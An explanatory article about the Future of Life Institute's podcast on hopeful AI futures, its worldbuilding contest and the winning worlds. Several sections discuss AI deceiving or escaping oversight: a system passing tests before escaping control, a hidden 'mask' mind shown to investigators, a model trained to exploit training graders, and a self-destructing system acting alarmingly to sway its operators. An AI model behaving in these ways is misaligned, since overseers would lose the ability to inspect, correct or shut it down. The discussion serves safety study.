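# Guillaume Riesen and "Imagine A World", the Future of Life Institute's podcast on hopeful AI futures

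## Who is Guillaume Riesen, and why did the series ask for hopeful AI futures?

*Imagine A World* is an eight-episode podcast about fictional good futures with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), all set in 2045. Its producer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants to prevent catastrophes from powerful technologies such as AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In 2022, FLI ran a Worldbuilding Contest in which teams from many countries invented such futures in detail. In September and October 2023, it released the podcast's interviews with people behind the eight winning entries. Guillaume Riesen, a neuroscientist by training, hosted every episode.

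### The host

Riesen came to the podcast from doctoral research on vision at Stanford University. As he explained to Lee (2019), in *In the Spotlight*, each eye normally receives a slightly different image and the brain merges the two into one three-dimensional view. If the images differ too much, they compete and the viewer sees only one at a time, an effect called binocular rivalry. Riesen studied the cases in between. Researchers had usually treated merging and rivalry as separate processes, according to Smith-Kettlewell's *VPEM Journal Club Meeting* (2019), a research institute's notice of a talk on his paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Riesen and his co-authors asked whether the merged view and the two single-eye views might be three states of one system. In his subsequent dissertation, *Human perception of intermediately-fusible visual stimuli*, Riesen (2020) reported that some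 pairs of unchanging images produce both merging and rivalry over time.

He constantly made things alongside his research, including glass, ceramics, interlocking tile patterns and a light-up model of a Stanford tower for his adviser. In Stanford Medicine's *2016 Student in Focus* (2016), he said he had picked neuroscience because his interests were too broad and he wanted a subject that could combine them. Asked whether he cared more about enjoying a research question or about its importance for humanity, he leaned towards enjoyment but thought that might change.

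Riesen started his YouTube channel in high school. He had taught himself to juggle from written instructions, using balled-up socks, and found it slow, so he filmed the tutorials he wished he'd had. He later made science videos. By 2019 the most popular was a demonstration in which viewers shake a card with a small hole in front of one eye and see the shadows of the blood vessels at the back of that eye. Another, on ketamine as a treatment for depression, took second place in the Society for Neuroscience's Brain Awareness Video Contest, as BrainFacts' *How Ketamine Treats Depression* (2019) confirms. He told Lee that he wanted to work in education, with hands-on, active learning, and his Stanford University profile, *Guillaume Riesen*, adds design to these goals. I found no reliable account of his career after the series.

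Riesen is not a specialist in AI, and he does not pose as one in the interviews. In the fifth episode, an interview with the contest's winner, Mako Yass, he admits that he has never fully understood why people who worry about AI often assume that intelligence, independence and power will all arrive together. He asks why they could not come separately, as a listener new to the subject might.

### The contest and its rules

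Worldbuilding is the construction of a coherent, detailed fictional world, usually as the setting for a novel or film. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, a physicist and one of FLI's leaders, gives *Star Wars* as an example. Faster-than-light travel is easy there, clever robots are apparently hard to build, and a viewer would notice if something from *Star Trek* appeared. The contest, which he and Yelizarova organised, asked entrants to describe the real world in 2045 in a way that was plausible, consistent and showed a future worth living in.

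The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists the ground rules for the imagined world of 2045. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China hold a steady if uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not a dystopia. Yelizarova said 2045 was chosen because most people now living can expect to see it. Aguirre said FLI had held politics roughly constant to keep attention on AI. He conceded that it was awkward to combine a technology able to do most human work with an otherwise familiar world. Entrants had to explain how both could be true.

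An entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one figure (a change in GDP, say) for each year
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045
- short answers to 14 prompts, on matters such as how AGI had stayed under control, how countries had avoided an AI arms race, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live
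- one piece of art, music, video or other non-text media.

The prompts made it hard for teams to be vague. A team that described a peaceful world had to say when the peace treaty was signed and make it consistent with the rest of the scenario.

FLI received entries from 144 teams, with 352 members in 44 countries, and the judges chose 20 finalists. The public could comment on the finalists for a month before the judges ranked them. FLI advertised up to $100,000 in prizes. First place was worth $20,000, the two second places $10,000 each, the five third places $2,000 each and the ten fourth places $1,000 each, and the judges could add up to five discretionary awards of $2,000. These add up to $70,000. The rest was presumably for a bonus that grew with team size, since a team of five received double.

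The rules required every entry to include survival and peace, so the winning worlds don't show how likely a good outcome is. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction. The rules still provoked an argument when FLI announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members study risks from AI. The first objection was that the rules contradicted themselves. One commenter expected AI far beyond human ability within a couple of years of AGI, followed immediately by upheaval, and so thought no story with five calm years of AGI could be plausible. An organiser replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site, where users then gave about a 20% chance to a gap of more than five years between AGI and superintelligence. By that estimate the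 scenario was unlikely but possible, which was all the contest needed.

A commenter with the username kokotajlod raised a more damaging point. If someone had asked for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020, he wrote, writers would have imagined a less infectious virus, better masks and more obedient citizens, and a government that relied on those stories would have planned badly. Writers of AI stories could make the same mistake by quietly assuming that the technology develops slowly or that its dangers are easy to fix. He suggested treating such facts as given and letting the happy ending come from what people do, however difficult. The organiser agreed that good outcomes through "agency rather than luck" were the interesting ones.

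One finalist returned to the thread to admit that his own world made the adoption of new political institutions look effortless, when it was unlikely. He was also surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries were about large companies and the climate, and by how few entrants seemed to realise that controlling AI is hard. Unlikely assumptions matter most for one of FLI's stated aims, finding policy ideas in the entries, because an idea that works only in a lucky world is a poor candidate for policy.

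### The episodes

Each episode runs for about an hour and opens with a remark from the guest and an announcement that the ideas "are not to be taken as FLI-endorsed positions". Riesen then introduces the world and talks with one or two of its creators about life there, the troubles on the way to 2045, how the world compares with films and books, and what its creators hope readers will take from it. Scripted passages link these parts, with "I" plainly referring to Riesen in some and "we" referring to FLI in others.

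| Date (2023) | World | Guests | Prize | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Peace Through Prophecy | Jackson Wagner, Holly Oatley | Second | New ways of governing, with help from AI, let people cooperate |
| 5 September | Crossing Points | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke | Second | People whom technologists usually overlook help to shape AI |
| 12 September | Core Central | John Burden, Henry Shevlin | Second | One central AGI takes the world beyond nation states |
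| 19 September | Digital Nations | Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande | Probably third | Nations exist online without territory, and people raise AIs like children |
| 26 September | To Light | Mako Yass | First | A worldwide alliance builds safe AGI, and people can live indefinitely |
| 3 October | AI for the People | Chi Rainer Bornfree | Third | AI lets humans communicate with other animals |
| 10 October | Hall of Mirrors | Michael Vassar | Third | The only AGI stays in quarantine while lesser AI splits society into bubbles |
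| 17 October | Computing Counsel | Mark L | Third | Personal AI advisors defeat advertising and become companions |

FLI's episode notes don't list a placing for "Digital Nations". They list three other worlds as second-place winners, one more than planned, and three as third-place winners. Since there were eight winners and only one first prize, "Digital Nations" most likely placed third.

Some of the conversations took place long before their release. In the last episode, an interview with Mark L, Riesen says that he can picture a personalised internet far better than he could "a few weeks ago" because he has been playing with ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the recording probably dates from that winter, about nine or ten months before the episode came out. In the seventh episode, Michael Vassar mentions GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. When these two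 guests discuss current AI, they are describing the technology of those months.

Riesen occasionally pauses to define terms, three of which recur in every discussion of these worlds. For the contest, Yelizarova had described AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task. The series defines it more strictly, as a system more capable than a human at every task.

Narrow AI performs well at particular tasks but lacks the full range of human abilities. Riesen first gives the examples of playing chess and driving a car. Vassar corrects him, saying that the narrow AI in "Hall of Mirrors" is much broader and resembles the GPT models, which are at least fairly good at most intellectual tasks.

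Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Riesen compares a misaligned system to an evil genie that grants a wish in a harmful way nobody intended. He separates the technical problem of making a system reliably pursue a goal from the philosophical problem of choosing the goal. He also wonders whether the wishes of animals should count.

### The case for hope

In *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, an earlier podcast from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), host Ariel Conn said that FLI worked on catastrophic risks because it was confident of a great future beyond them. In the contest announcement, FLI argued that people need to know what they might gain from AI. Vivid pictures of disaster, such as those in films, make people react to the possibility of disaster and lose sight of its probability, and they may come to oppose the technology altogether. Reassurance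 about safety measures does not help much, it said, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. FLI found the potential gains hard to describe, since few people had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain, and it hoped that the contest entries would supply the details.

Aguirre's reasons had less to do with messaging. He thought society had stopped choosing goals and had come to treat technology and economics as forces to ride out. A parent who imagines only the accidents that could happen to a child, he said, protects the child but misses the child's opportunities. He also credited world-building with a practical result. At FLI's Augmented Intelligence Summit in 2019, some 40 or 50 people built a future world together, and the exercise produced the idea of AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users, as a lawyer must serve a client. Two published papers followed,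 and Aguirre doubted that FLI would have thought along those lines otherwise. One success reported by an organiser is weak evidence, but it does show an idea moving from a fictional world into real research.

The series reduces the argument to one sentence, which the narrator says on FLI's behalf when introducing Yass's views on fiction: "risk communication is at its most powerful when it's paired with hope". The narrator presents this as something "we feel" and cites no research for it. The narrator adds that the contest was meant to make the shared image of the future more positive without ending in an unrealistic utopia. Riesen then similarly suggested to Yass that if people can imagine a future they want, they will be motivated to make the changes that lead there. Yass agreed at once but, when asked for books or films that have this effect, could not think of any.

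Yass said dystopias are so common because writers expect that depicting a problem will motivate people. "I'm not sure how true that is," he added, but enough writers believe it. Riesen noticed that Yass's own world depends on this effect. In "To Light", countries unite after researchers show that an AI system is heading for catastrophe, and Riesen called that finding "the ultimate motivating dystopian fiction". The exchange is a reason to doubt any simple preference for hope, because in this world, which won first prize, fear unites the countries and a good future is their goal. That fits FLI's pairing of risk with hope fairly well, though a plot isn't evidence of how real audiences respond.

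Yass and Riesen were more convincing when they discussed how storytelling distorts risk. A villain needs a motive, and a long story needs humans who have a chance of winning, so films show malicious machines and robot armies. Yass worries more about a powerful system that is indifferent to people and takes over their habitat, much as humans have done to other species. That story would end too quickly to fill a film. If he is right, dystopian stories may leave people afraid of the wrong thing, which is a reason to want different stories, whether or not they are cheerful.

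Vassar told Riesen that optimism and pessimism are "intrinsically unhealthy concepts" and that people should simply try to have true beliefs. But he thought the prevailing gloom was a bias. In his view, prominent people live among miserable, fiercely competitive peers and assume the rest of the world is like that. He also thought people misread information. If scientists found that apples cause cancer, he said, nearly everyone would take it as bad news, yet the cancer rate would be unchanged and there would now be a way to lower it.

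He was equally unsentimental about his own entry, putting the chance that its social system would collapse before reaching the state he describes at more than 70%, perhaps more than 80%. Giving these odds largely answers kokotajlod's objection, because readers can see how much luck the story needs.

Mark L thinks hopeful fiction works by inspiring people to build the appealing technologies it describes. His example is the communicator in *Star Trek*, which he thinks partly inspired the flip phone, though he grants that other people had imagined such devices too. This is believable for gadgets, which one company can build and sell. But the contest mostly asked for things that no single reader could bring about, such as avoiding wars, sharing wealth and keeping AGI under control. Fiction can also make a bad idea attractive. Mark L's own world includes an early method of controlling AI that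 he wrote as a mistake, and in the interview he warned listeners more than once not to try it.

The harshest critic on the forum, Czynski, thought the project was dishonest. He argued that any truly good future would frighten people today, just as the present would have shocked Benjamin Franklin, so a contest for appealing futures could produce only propaganda. Another commenter replied that entrants had to describe 2045, not the final state of civilisation, and that an honest account of something good should sound good, if also a little strange. That reply is partly persuasive. The finished series also makes poor propaganda, because its eight worlds conflict with one another, FLI disowns them all, and in one of them AI has left hundreds of millions of people in what Vassar calls pornographic universes.

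### Reception and later work

The contest drew more visible debate than the podcast did. The forum announcement collected 55 comments. On the podcast platform Zencastr, the series' own feed shows 78 plays for the episode on "To Light" and 31 for the one on "Hall of Mirrors". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) interview with Mark L shows 284 plays on FLI's main podcast feed. These counts are a poor guide to the total audience because they leave out Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, where FLI also published the series.

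FLI had already begun a follow-up by the time it announced the winners. Jones (2022) reported in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* on a scriptwriting contest with Hollywood, Health and Society and the Writers Guild of America East. The contest invited pilot episodes for a television series set in a hopeful and achievable future, with some explanation of how the world got there. Aguirre and Yelizarova discussed their contest in an interview on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, whose makers collect positive scenarios for the future.

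More recently, FLI's most prominent work has returned to warning. Aguirre's study *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent AI agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who build them. FLI titled its August 2026 newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet" and its September one "Dangerously close". Others still describe desirable AI in detail. Forethought's *Design Sketches* outline tools, similar to the advisors in "Computing Counsel", that would help people make choices they endorse on reflection. The designers call these tools "angels-on-the-shoulder" and warn of "fallen angels", similar systems that would constrain or manipulate their users.

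## How did the imagined worlds keep advanced AI safe?

When Riesen interviewed Mako Yass about "To Light", they discussed the philosophical half of alignment, which is choosing a goal. Riesen asked how any one goal could fit everyone's wishes, perhaps including those of animals.

Yass hoped that nobody would have to spell out an AI system's goal, because he said people who write down exactly what they want tend to get it wrong. He would rather have the system work out what the world's humans and animals want. Riesen asked what should happen when those wants conflict. Yass's answer was cooperative bargaining theory, the mathematics of reaching agreement between parties who want different things. Its best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Suppose that two parties value a deal at u₁ and u₂, and would be left with d₁ and d₂ if they failed to agree. Nash's rule picks the possible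 deal with the largest product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), which favours deals that leave both better off. But the theory doesn't determine who counts as a party, so someone must first decide whether to include animals such as chickens.

Yass conceded that the theory needs far more work. He also doubts that people know what they want. In his world, a machine can print out a person's deepest desires, and he suspects the results would be embarrassing because people may want pleasure and pretend otherwise to seem sophisticated. A system that satisfied those desires might build a world that few people would defend in public.

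### Could intelligence arrive without power?

The technical problem worries Yass because he expects the danger to come suddenly. He assumes that if developers keep training more powerful systems, one of them will start to set its own strategies and act on its own, an assumption he calls "the naturalness of agency". He thinks nobody will be able to turn it off by then, and that people usually get things wrong the first time.

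Riesen questioned whether intelligence and power must arrive together, and suggested that a system could become rational but remain confined. Yass replied that this would be a good outcome, because people could use a very intelligent system that did not seek power to design one that was certainly aligned, and then release only the second.

That reply accepts the possibility but doesn't explain why Yass expects something worse. His reason, which he has given in writing, is that power helps with almost any goal. A system whose only goal was to fill the world with tetrahedra would still gain by escaping human control, and it would have to pass its tests before it could escape. Good behaviour in a laboratory would therefore reveal little about the system's goals.

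Yass's world nevertheless contains something close to what Riesen had in mind. Before AGI arrives, one AI system invents materials, tests them and runs the factories that make them, but it does not understand itself well enough to improve its own intelligence. Yass told Riesen that such a system is conceivable and could make society much richer, but warned that the era of such systems might be short.

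### Demoncatting in "To Light"

If behaviour is poor evidence of a system's aims, investigators need to look inside the system, and Yass's plan for doing so is called demoncatting. Riesen says the name is short for "demonstrating a catastrophic trajectory". Yass prefers "cataclysmic" to "catastrophic" because he fears that leaders who learned to forbid every drastic change would also forbid the best ones.

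The plan has four steps:

1. Find where the system stores its knowledge and decode the format. Investigators would look for patterns that any capable system's knowledge should contain, such as mathematical theories or everyday facts. If two unknown symbols share a property and one is "above" the other, they might stand for a blue sky and a blue sea, or for many other things. Thousands of further connections would rule out the alternatives.
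2. Find the process by which the system consults its own knowledge, and send questions through it. The system would not know that anyone was asking, so it would answer as truthfully as it answers itself.
3. Ask about the future in physical terms. One of Yass's questions is how many human-shaped skeletons the system expects in the solar system in 1,000 years if it gets unmonitored internet access. Another is whether the Earth will lose most of its mass.
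4. Take any alarming answers to world leaders. The narrator imagines a team reporting that a new AI system expects human extinction within 50 years of its release. In "To Light", the fright leads to a global alliance.

Yass does not claim the method can certify a system as safe. A sharp fall in the number of skeletons might mean that everyone had died, or that people had chosen to live in some other form, and he could not find a physical question that distinguishes the two. A cunning system might also construct a harmless "mask" mind for investigators to read while a small hidden part stayed in control. He says he does not know how to prevent this. But demoncatting can work as an alarm even if it misses many dangerous systems, provided it catches one clearly enough to frighten governments.

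Riesen compared the process to mind reading, or digging into a system's subconscious. Yass described it as bypassing the part of the system designed to communicate with others. He conceded that this could be very difficult if people kept building AI on large language models, which in a sense "know how to lie before they know how to care" about truth. Riesen also asked why researchers would look for bad news about their own systems. Yass answered that none of them wants to die because of a misaligned AI. But he admitted that organisations don't always act on such motives, and suggested funding alignment teams in every AI research organisation with large amounts of public money.

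Developers did keep building on language models, and researchers have learned to read some of what happens inside them. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a Llama model. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. This is encouraging given Yass's worry about lying, but they judged such detectors too weak to be a robust defence.

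Work on questioning a model's internals comes closer to his second step. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua, Dumas and colleagues trained language models to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in plain language. The examined model never receives the questions. The method could recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model, even when the text that model was processing contained no hint of them.

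The nearest test for hidden aims is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model a secret goal. The goal was to do whatever the model believed the automated graders used in training would score highly, including exploiting their flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it using the model's internals, training data and behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

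These experiments cover parts of demoncatting on a small scale. The researchers had arranged the lie or planted the secret themselves, so they could check the result. An investigator looking for a goal that arose by accident would have no known answer to check against. None of the three teams decoded a model's knowledge as a whole or extracted its forecast for humanity, and Yass's plan depends on such a forecast existing in a readable form.

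### The death drive in "Computing Counsel"

"Computing Counsel" includes a much cruder safeguard. Its designers give early AI systems a "death drive", a strong urge to destroy themselves, which operators must continually counteract. If a system goes rogue, nobody counteracts the urge and the system shuts itself down.

In the podcast episode on this world, Riesen asked whether the death drive made the systems hostages that might resent it and look for ways to destroy themselves without anyone noticing. Mark L agreed that this was a risk and that "hostages" was a fair word, but he thought resentment would matter only once a system was sentient, meaning able to have experiences. The earliest systems in his story are not sentient and only work to remove a signal. Riesen compared them to the body's cells, which can destroy themselves when something goes wrong, and Mark L accepted the comparison.

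He warned listeners not to try this method, which he had written as a hasty measure that frightened people might adopt. In the story, a system mistakes similar systems for parts of itself and destroys them. Riesen's question points to a further problem. If a system wants to be shut down and its operators keep it running, it has a reason to do something alarming enough to change their minds, which could be the kind of harm the safeguard was supposed to prevent.

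Mark L also said that humans find it almost insane that anything could prefer to die, but that this aversion comes from evolution and need not exist in every mind. Octopuses die after reproducing, and ants and bees go into overwhelmingly fatal situations without hesitation. He is probably right that a designed mind could lack the fear of death. That alone would not make it safe, however, because a system with any goal has a practical reason to keep running until it achieves that goal. Yass made a similar argument about power.

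### Siren's quarantine in "Hall of Mirrors"

In the world imagined by Michael Vassar's team, DeepMind keeps the only AGI, Siren, isolated under tight guard and screens everyone who has contact with it. Siren has written a few books on carefully chosen topics and composed music, and even people who only listen to the music must accept monitoring afterwards.

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Riesen asked what wider effect Siren has on its world. Vassar replied that it has none by design, because allowing it more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately. The company still releases Siren's music, on the assumption that music poses no threat to human survival. Vassar called this assumption "basically reasonable" under normal circumstances. But if so little influence could end the world, the release is hard to explain, because a mistake about a single song could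 be fatal.

Riesen then asked whether a good future with AGI requires this much protection. Vassar said it definitely does, unless humanity can make thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress in 20 years, which he found laughable. He thought this much progress might be possible within a century, with help from AI and other ways of enhancing the mind. His quarantine therefore gives humanity time to work on the philosophical half of Riesen's problem. It does not align Siren, and Vassar accepted that his world would eventually need a more permanent solution.

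Several things slow AI down in Vassar's world, including the cost of computing, scarce expertise and political fights that leave the field short of money. Most people also can't tell Siren from the lesser AI they use every day, so almost nobody outside DeepMind funds or pursues AGI. His best guess was that humanity would survive in the real world because AGI would take much longer to arrive than in his story. The contest required AGI by 2040, and he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive so soon and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

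Yass had told Riesen nearly the opposite. He thought it fairly likely that AGI would arrive about four years after self-driving cars and far exceed human abilities, with no long period in between when robots did everyday tasks. He accepted that progress could be gradual, and objected mainly to how confidently science fiction assumes it will be.

In the 2045 Vassar expects, Siren is the only AI that could do important original mathematics or make even the smallest contribution to physics. But OpenAI's models did such mathematics in 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language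 that lets a computer check every step.

An ability that Vassar gave only to a quarantined AGI in 2045 arrived 19 years early. This is strong evidence against his picture of slow progress, but weaker evidence about the odds he gave for survival, which he judged without any calculation.

The proof also makes Riesen's question to Yass more pressing. OpenAI's models gained one of the abilities that set Siren apart, but no one has shown that they surpass humans at every task. If abilities arrive one at a time, there may be no clear moment when a useful tool becomes an AGI, but a plan like Vassar's depends on knowing which system to confine.

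### The digital persons of "Digital Nations"

"Digital Nations", a world imagined by a Kenyan team, relies on upbringing to keep AI safe. Its "digital persons" are modeled on biological brains and have an inner life. According to the Future of Life Institute's episode notes, humans raise them in digital nurseries instead of training them on data.

In this world, systems like ChatGPT reach a limit, and AI with a human-like mind requires a new kind of computer. Conrad Whitaker proposed testing whether a system can do more than recombine its training material by giving it everything people had written by 1905 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. The 2026 proof does not pass that test, since human mathematicians had already posed the conjecture, but it makes a low limit on such systems less plausible. Whitaker was not attached to the idea himself, and said he would not bet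 on the new computer, which the story needed.

According to the Future of Life Institute interview, the people of this world try several ways of raising digital persons to behave well. Strict control produces stunted or even suicidal ones. The successful nurseries let digital persons argue with humans and with one another, make mistakes and correct them. Whitaker reasoned that suppression makes even schoolchildren want to rebel, and that rebellion by a powerful AI would be more dangerous. A digital person free to create and discover should instead find contentment and form relationships. Tracey Kamande added that strict settings cause resentment and that people who feel safe to disagree solve problems faster.

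In what he called "a darker twist", Riesen asked whether the team would change its mind about how to raise children if an oppressive upbringing turned out to produce the most effective digital persons. Whitaker said that he was open to correction in principle but found the scenario hard to believe. It reminded him of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that makes people happy by removing their choices. He assumed that many digital persons would reject such an environment if they fully understood it. His ethical objection is fair, but Riesen's question also exposes a gap in the safety argument, because the team assumes that treating digital persons kindly also makes them safe.

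Digital people have other safeguards besides kindness. They are reluctant to upgrade themselves quickly because a sudden change would disturb their sense of self, and they become anxious if they have to process information too fast. When Riesen asked where these limits came from, Whitaker acknowledged that the team had needed something to prevent a "runaway computation explosion" and had borrowed from human psychology, in which hard thinking becomes tiring and overstimulation can cause panic. The world's safety depends heavily on these limits, but the team assumed that digital people would have them, and a developer who wanted a faster system would have good reason to build one without the anxiety.

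### Do the systems themselves matter?

The death drive and the nurseries both raise the question of whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. In "Computing Counsel", people first treat AI as a tool, then half-jokingly give their systems personalities, and by 2045 accept them as persons, though not as humans. They look back on the death drive as a tragedy.

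Mark L thinks this change would come more easily than Riesen might expect. People who have lost their jobs to AI are angry with it at first, but after years of help from an AI advisor they come to see it as a friend, and humans readily attribute feelings to things that are not human. This is a believable account of how opinion could shift, but opinion could shift the same way if the systems felt nothing. Riesen then asked whether there is something wrong with creating beings just to support people. Mark L was sure there is, but said his team had not explored the problem and the humans in his story would probably regard the arrangement as a fact of life.

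AI companies have since begun to take the question seriously. Anthropic carried out the first welfare assessment of a leading AI model before its release, according to *Digital Minds*, a reading guide to the subject. The model, Claude Opus 4, consistently preferred to avoid harm and showed apparent distress at harmful requests. It remains deeply uncertain whether such behaviour indicates moral status.

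Whitaker and Kamande built their world on the prediction that AI becomes dangerous when people deny it freedom and respect. In October 2026, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The rule took effect in November and covers only extreme cases, so users can still lose their temper or write dark fiction. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). Contrary to Whitaker and Kamande, he predicts that models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

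## Who governs in these futures, and how do countries cooperate?

Inspecting AI systems, or locking one away, requires an authority that can make developers comply. The teams disagreed about who should hold that authority, and their candidates range from people betting on the effects of laws to a supercomputer under Antarctica.

### Bets and local experiments in "Peace Through Prophecy"

Jackson Wagner's team thought existing governments were too slow and quarrelsome to handle advanced AI, and saw the response to COVID as proof, so their story begins with government reform. Wagner described the plot in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. Governments first adopt better ways of making decisions, with help from AI. These reforms spread because countries want to outgrow their rivals and because each reform makes the next easier to pass. The more capable governments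 then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan.

The most important new institution is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a railway opens by 2030, and it sells for 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 45% buys, expecting an average profit of 15 cents. This pushes the price up, while traders who think the chance is 20% sell and push it down. If the price settles at 38 cents, outsiders can read it as a probability of about 38%. People who know something useful can profit by trading on it, while people who are often wrong lose money and therefore influence over the price.

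In Wagner's United States, people still elect Congress, but instead of passing laws directly, Congress maintains an index of things that people value, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on how each proposed law would change the index. For example, the index might run from 0 to 100, with a contract paying one cent per point. Some contracts count only if the law passes and others only if it fails, and traders get their money back on whichever kind does not apply. If the first kind sells for 64 cents and the second for 61, traders expect the index to be three points higher with the law than without it. The law then passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects people's rights.

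The economist Robin Hanson proposed this system, known as futarchy, more than 20 years ago and summarized it as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". The Tony Blair Institute, which quotes this summary, has argued for testing prediction markets in government.

In the story, the reforms begin in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork. Most provinces stop at online services like Estonia's. A few go further by letting AI models adjust taxes, using AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combining AI with prediction markets. These trials go better than anyone expected, and most of the world eventually adopts some version of them.

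Starting locally is sensible, because a province can abandon a failed experiment without much harm to the rest of the country. The evidence for the markets themselves is weaker. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson recalls that two decades ago the markets did best at replacing focus groups and picking new projects, where managers were not used to giving opinions. Those markets typically predicted their own closing prices, but Wagner's Congress needs to know the consequences of a choice.

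Betting on public decisions also creates new temptations. In Wagner's system, a trader with a large bet on a law would have a reason to tamper with the index. Goodell Ugalde pointed out in *How Markets Price Reality* that prediction markets already cover elections, wars and court rulings, and that they attach money to public processes as well as to their results. Local governments can also stop such experiments. Minnesota recently made prediction markets a crime, and Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson (2026) discussed the law in *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* as part of a wider backlash against betting platforms.

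In its notes for the episode, the Future of Life Institute asks whether governments will need a dramatic event, such as an AI-driven war, before they act. Wagner's story suggests they will. In 2038, American and Chinese military AI systems recommend more aggressive deployments in response to ambiguous manoeuvres in the South China Sea, and each side's moves alarm the other. For about a day, both countries believe they are being invaded. High-level talks end the crisis, and in 2040 the frightened powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the leading AI projects into one international programme, control the supply of chips and suppress advanced research elsewhere.

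Wagner thinks the powers could agree because nobody can tell who would win or lose from superintelligent AI. He compares their position to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people design a society without knowing their own place in it. But the comparison fails for any country that believes it is ahead.

### One central AGI in "Core Central"

Wagner's team spreads power among many experiments, but a team of seven Cambridge academics gives most of it to one system. Five of the seven worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes Core Central, which runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, underground in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. Core Central directs lesser "cores" for continents, regions and subjects. The cores are too alien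 to talk to, so people deal with friendly "avatars" that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

Countries join because members live visibly better than their neighbours. By 2043 every government uses the system, and the timeline ends just before a vote on a single world government.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Riesen asked John Burden whether a good outcome requires a single AGI. Burden said it depends on the kind of system, but two powerful AGIs acting on their own could be dangerous even if both meant well, because slightly different values might lead them into conflict, with humanity caught between them. He added that making decisions centrally helps with problems such as climate change, where each country gains by leaving the sacrifices to others. Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate catastrophic risks, said unity seemed a good goal for a contest about hopeful futures,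 though she did not know how realistic it was. The team worried about treating very different regions alike, so it gave communities their own cores.

Burden acknowledged that this much centralisation could lead to totalitarianism, but he hoped that people and the AI would keep each other in check. The main safeguard is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a United Nations agency in which about 10,000 people work with parts of the AI system to look for cores that have gone wrong. Its independence is doubtful, because an AI system founded it and some of its inspectors are avatars, which take instructions from the cores they inspect. Burden also noted that the agency can only keep an aligned system aligned, so someone must already have solved the problem of aligning it.

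Another safeguard, "intent analysis", shows how the AI plans to reach a goal before it acts. Riesen objected that an intention is partly a story an agent tells about itself, and that the story may be misleading. Burden agreed that a system could deceive itself, but thought seeing the planned steps would at least let people veto the alarming ones.

Riesen then asked whether the system would cut out a core like a cancer if it developed a harmless new wish, such as composing the most beautiful music, and lose some diversity as a result. Burden suggested that the core might be able to change jobs, but he asked how anyone could be sure that a core that can drift from education to gardening won't drift from gardening to murder.

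Riesen described this world as a "mostly positive surveillance state". Burden replied that he had assumed people could opt out, and that privacy techniques would let the cores learn about the population without identifying individuals. He then said that people who opt in might receive more benefits, so refusing would put people at a disadvantage. Countries face the same pressure to join, and Burden was still unsure how he felt about the gap in power between members and outsiders. When Riesen asked about citizens who want weaker, independent AI systems of their own, Burden compared them to today's secession movements and left the problem for later. If every ministry relied on the cores, leaving would be very hard even where the law allowed it.

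"Core Central" and "Peace Through Prophecy" have the same problem with measurement. Riesen asked how an AI could tell whether people are fulfilled, and how it would avoid favouring things that are easy to count, such as GDP. Burden cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people start optimising for it. He hoped that using many measures would help, and Wagner's index depends on the same assumption.

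### States without territory

People in "Digital Nations" can leave a government much more easily. Rising seas drive most Tongans abroad, and the United Nations recognises Tonga as a digital state that issues passports and money without land. Other online communities then seek the same status, and by 2045 people can belong to several nations at once. Some digital persons also start nations, and must persuade humans to join.

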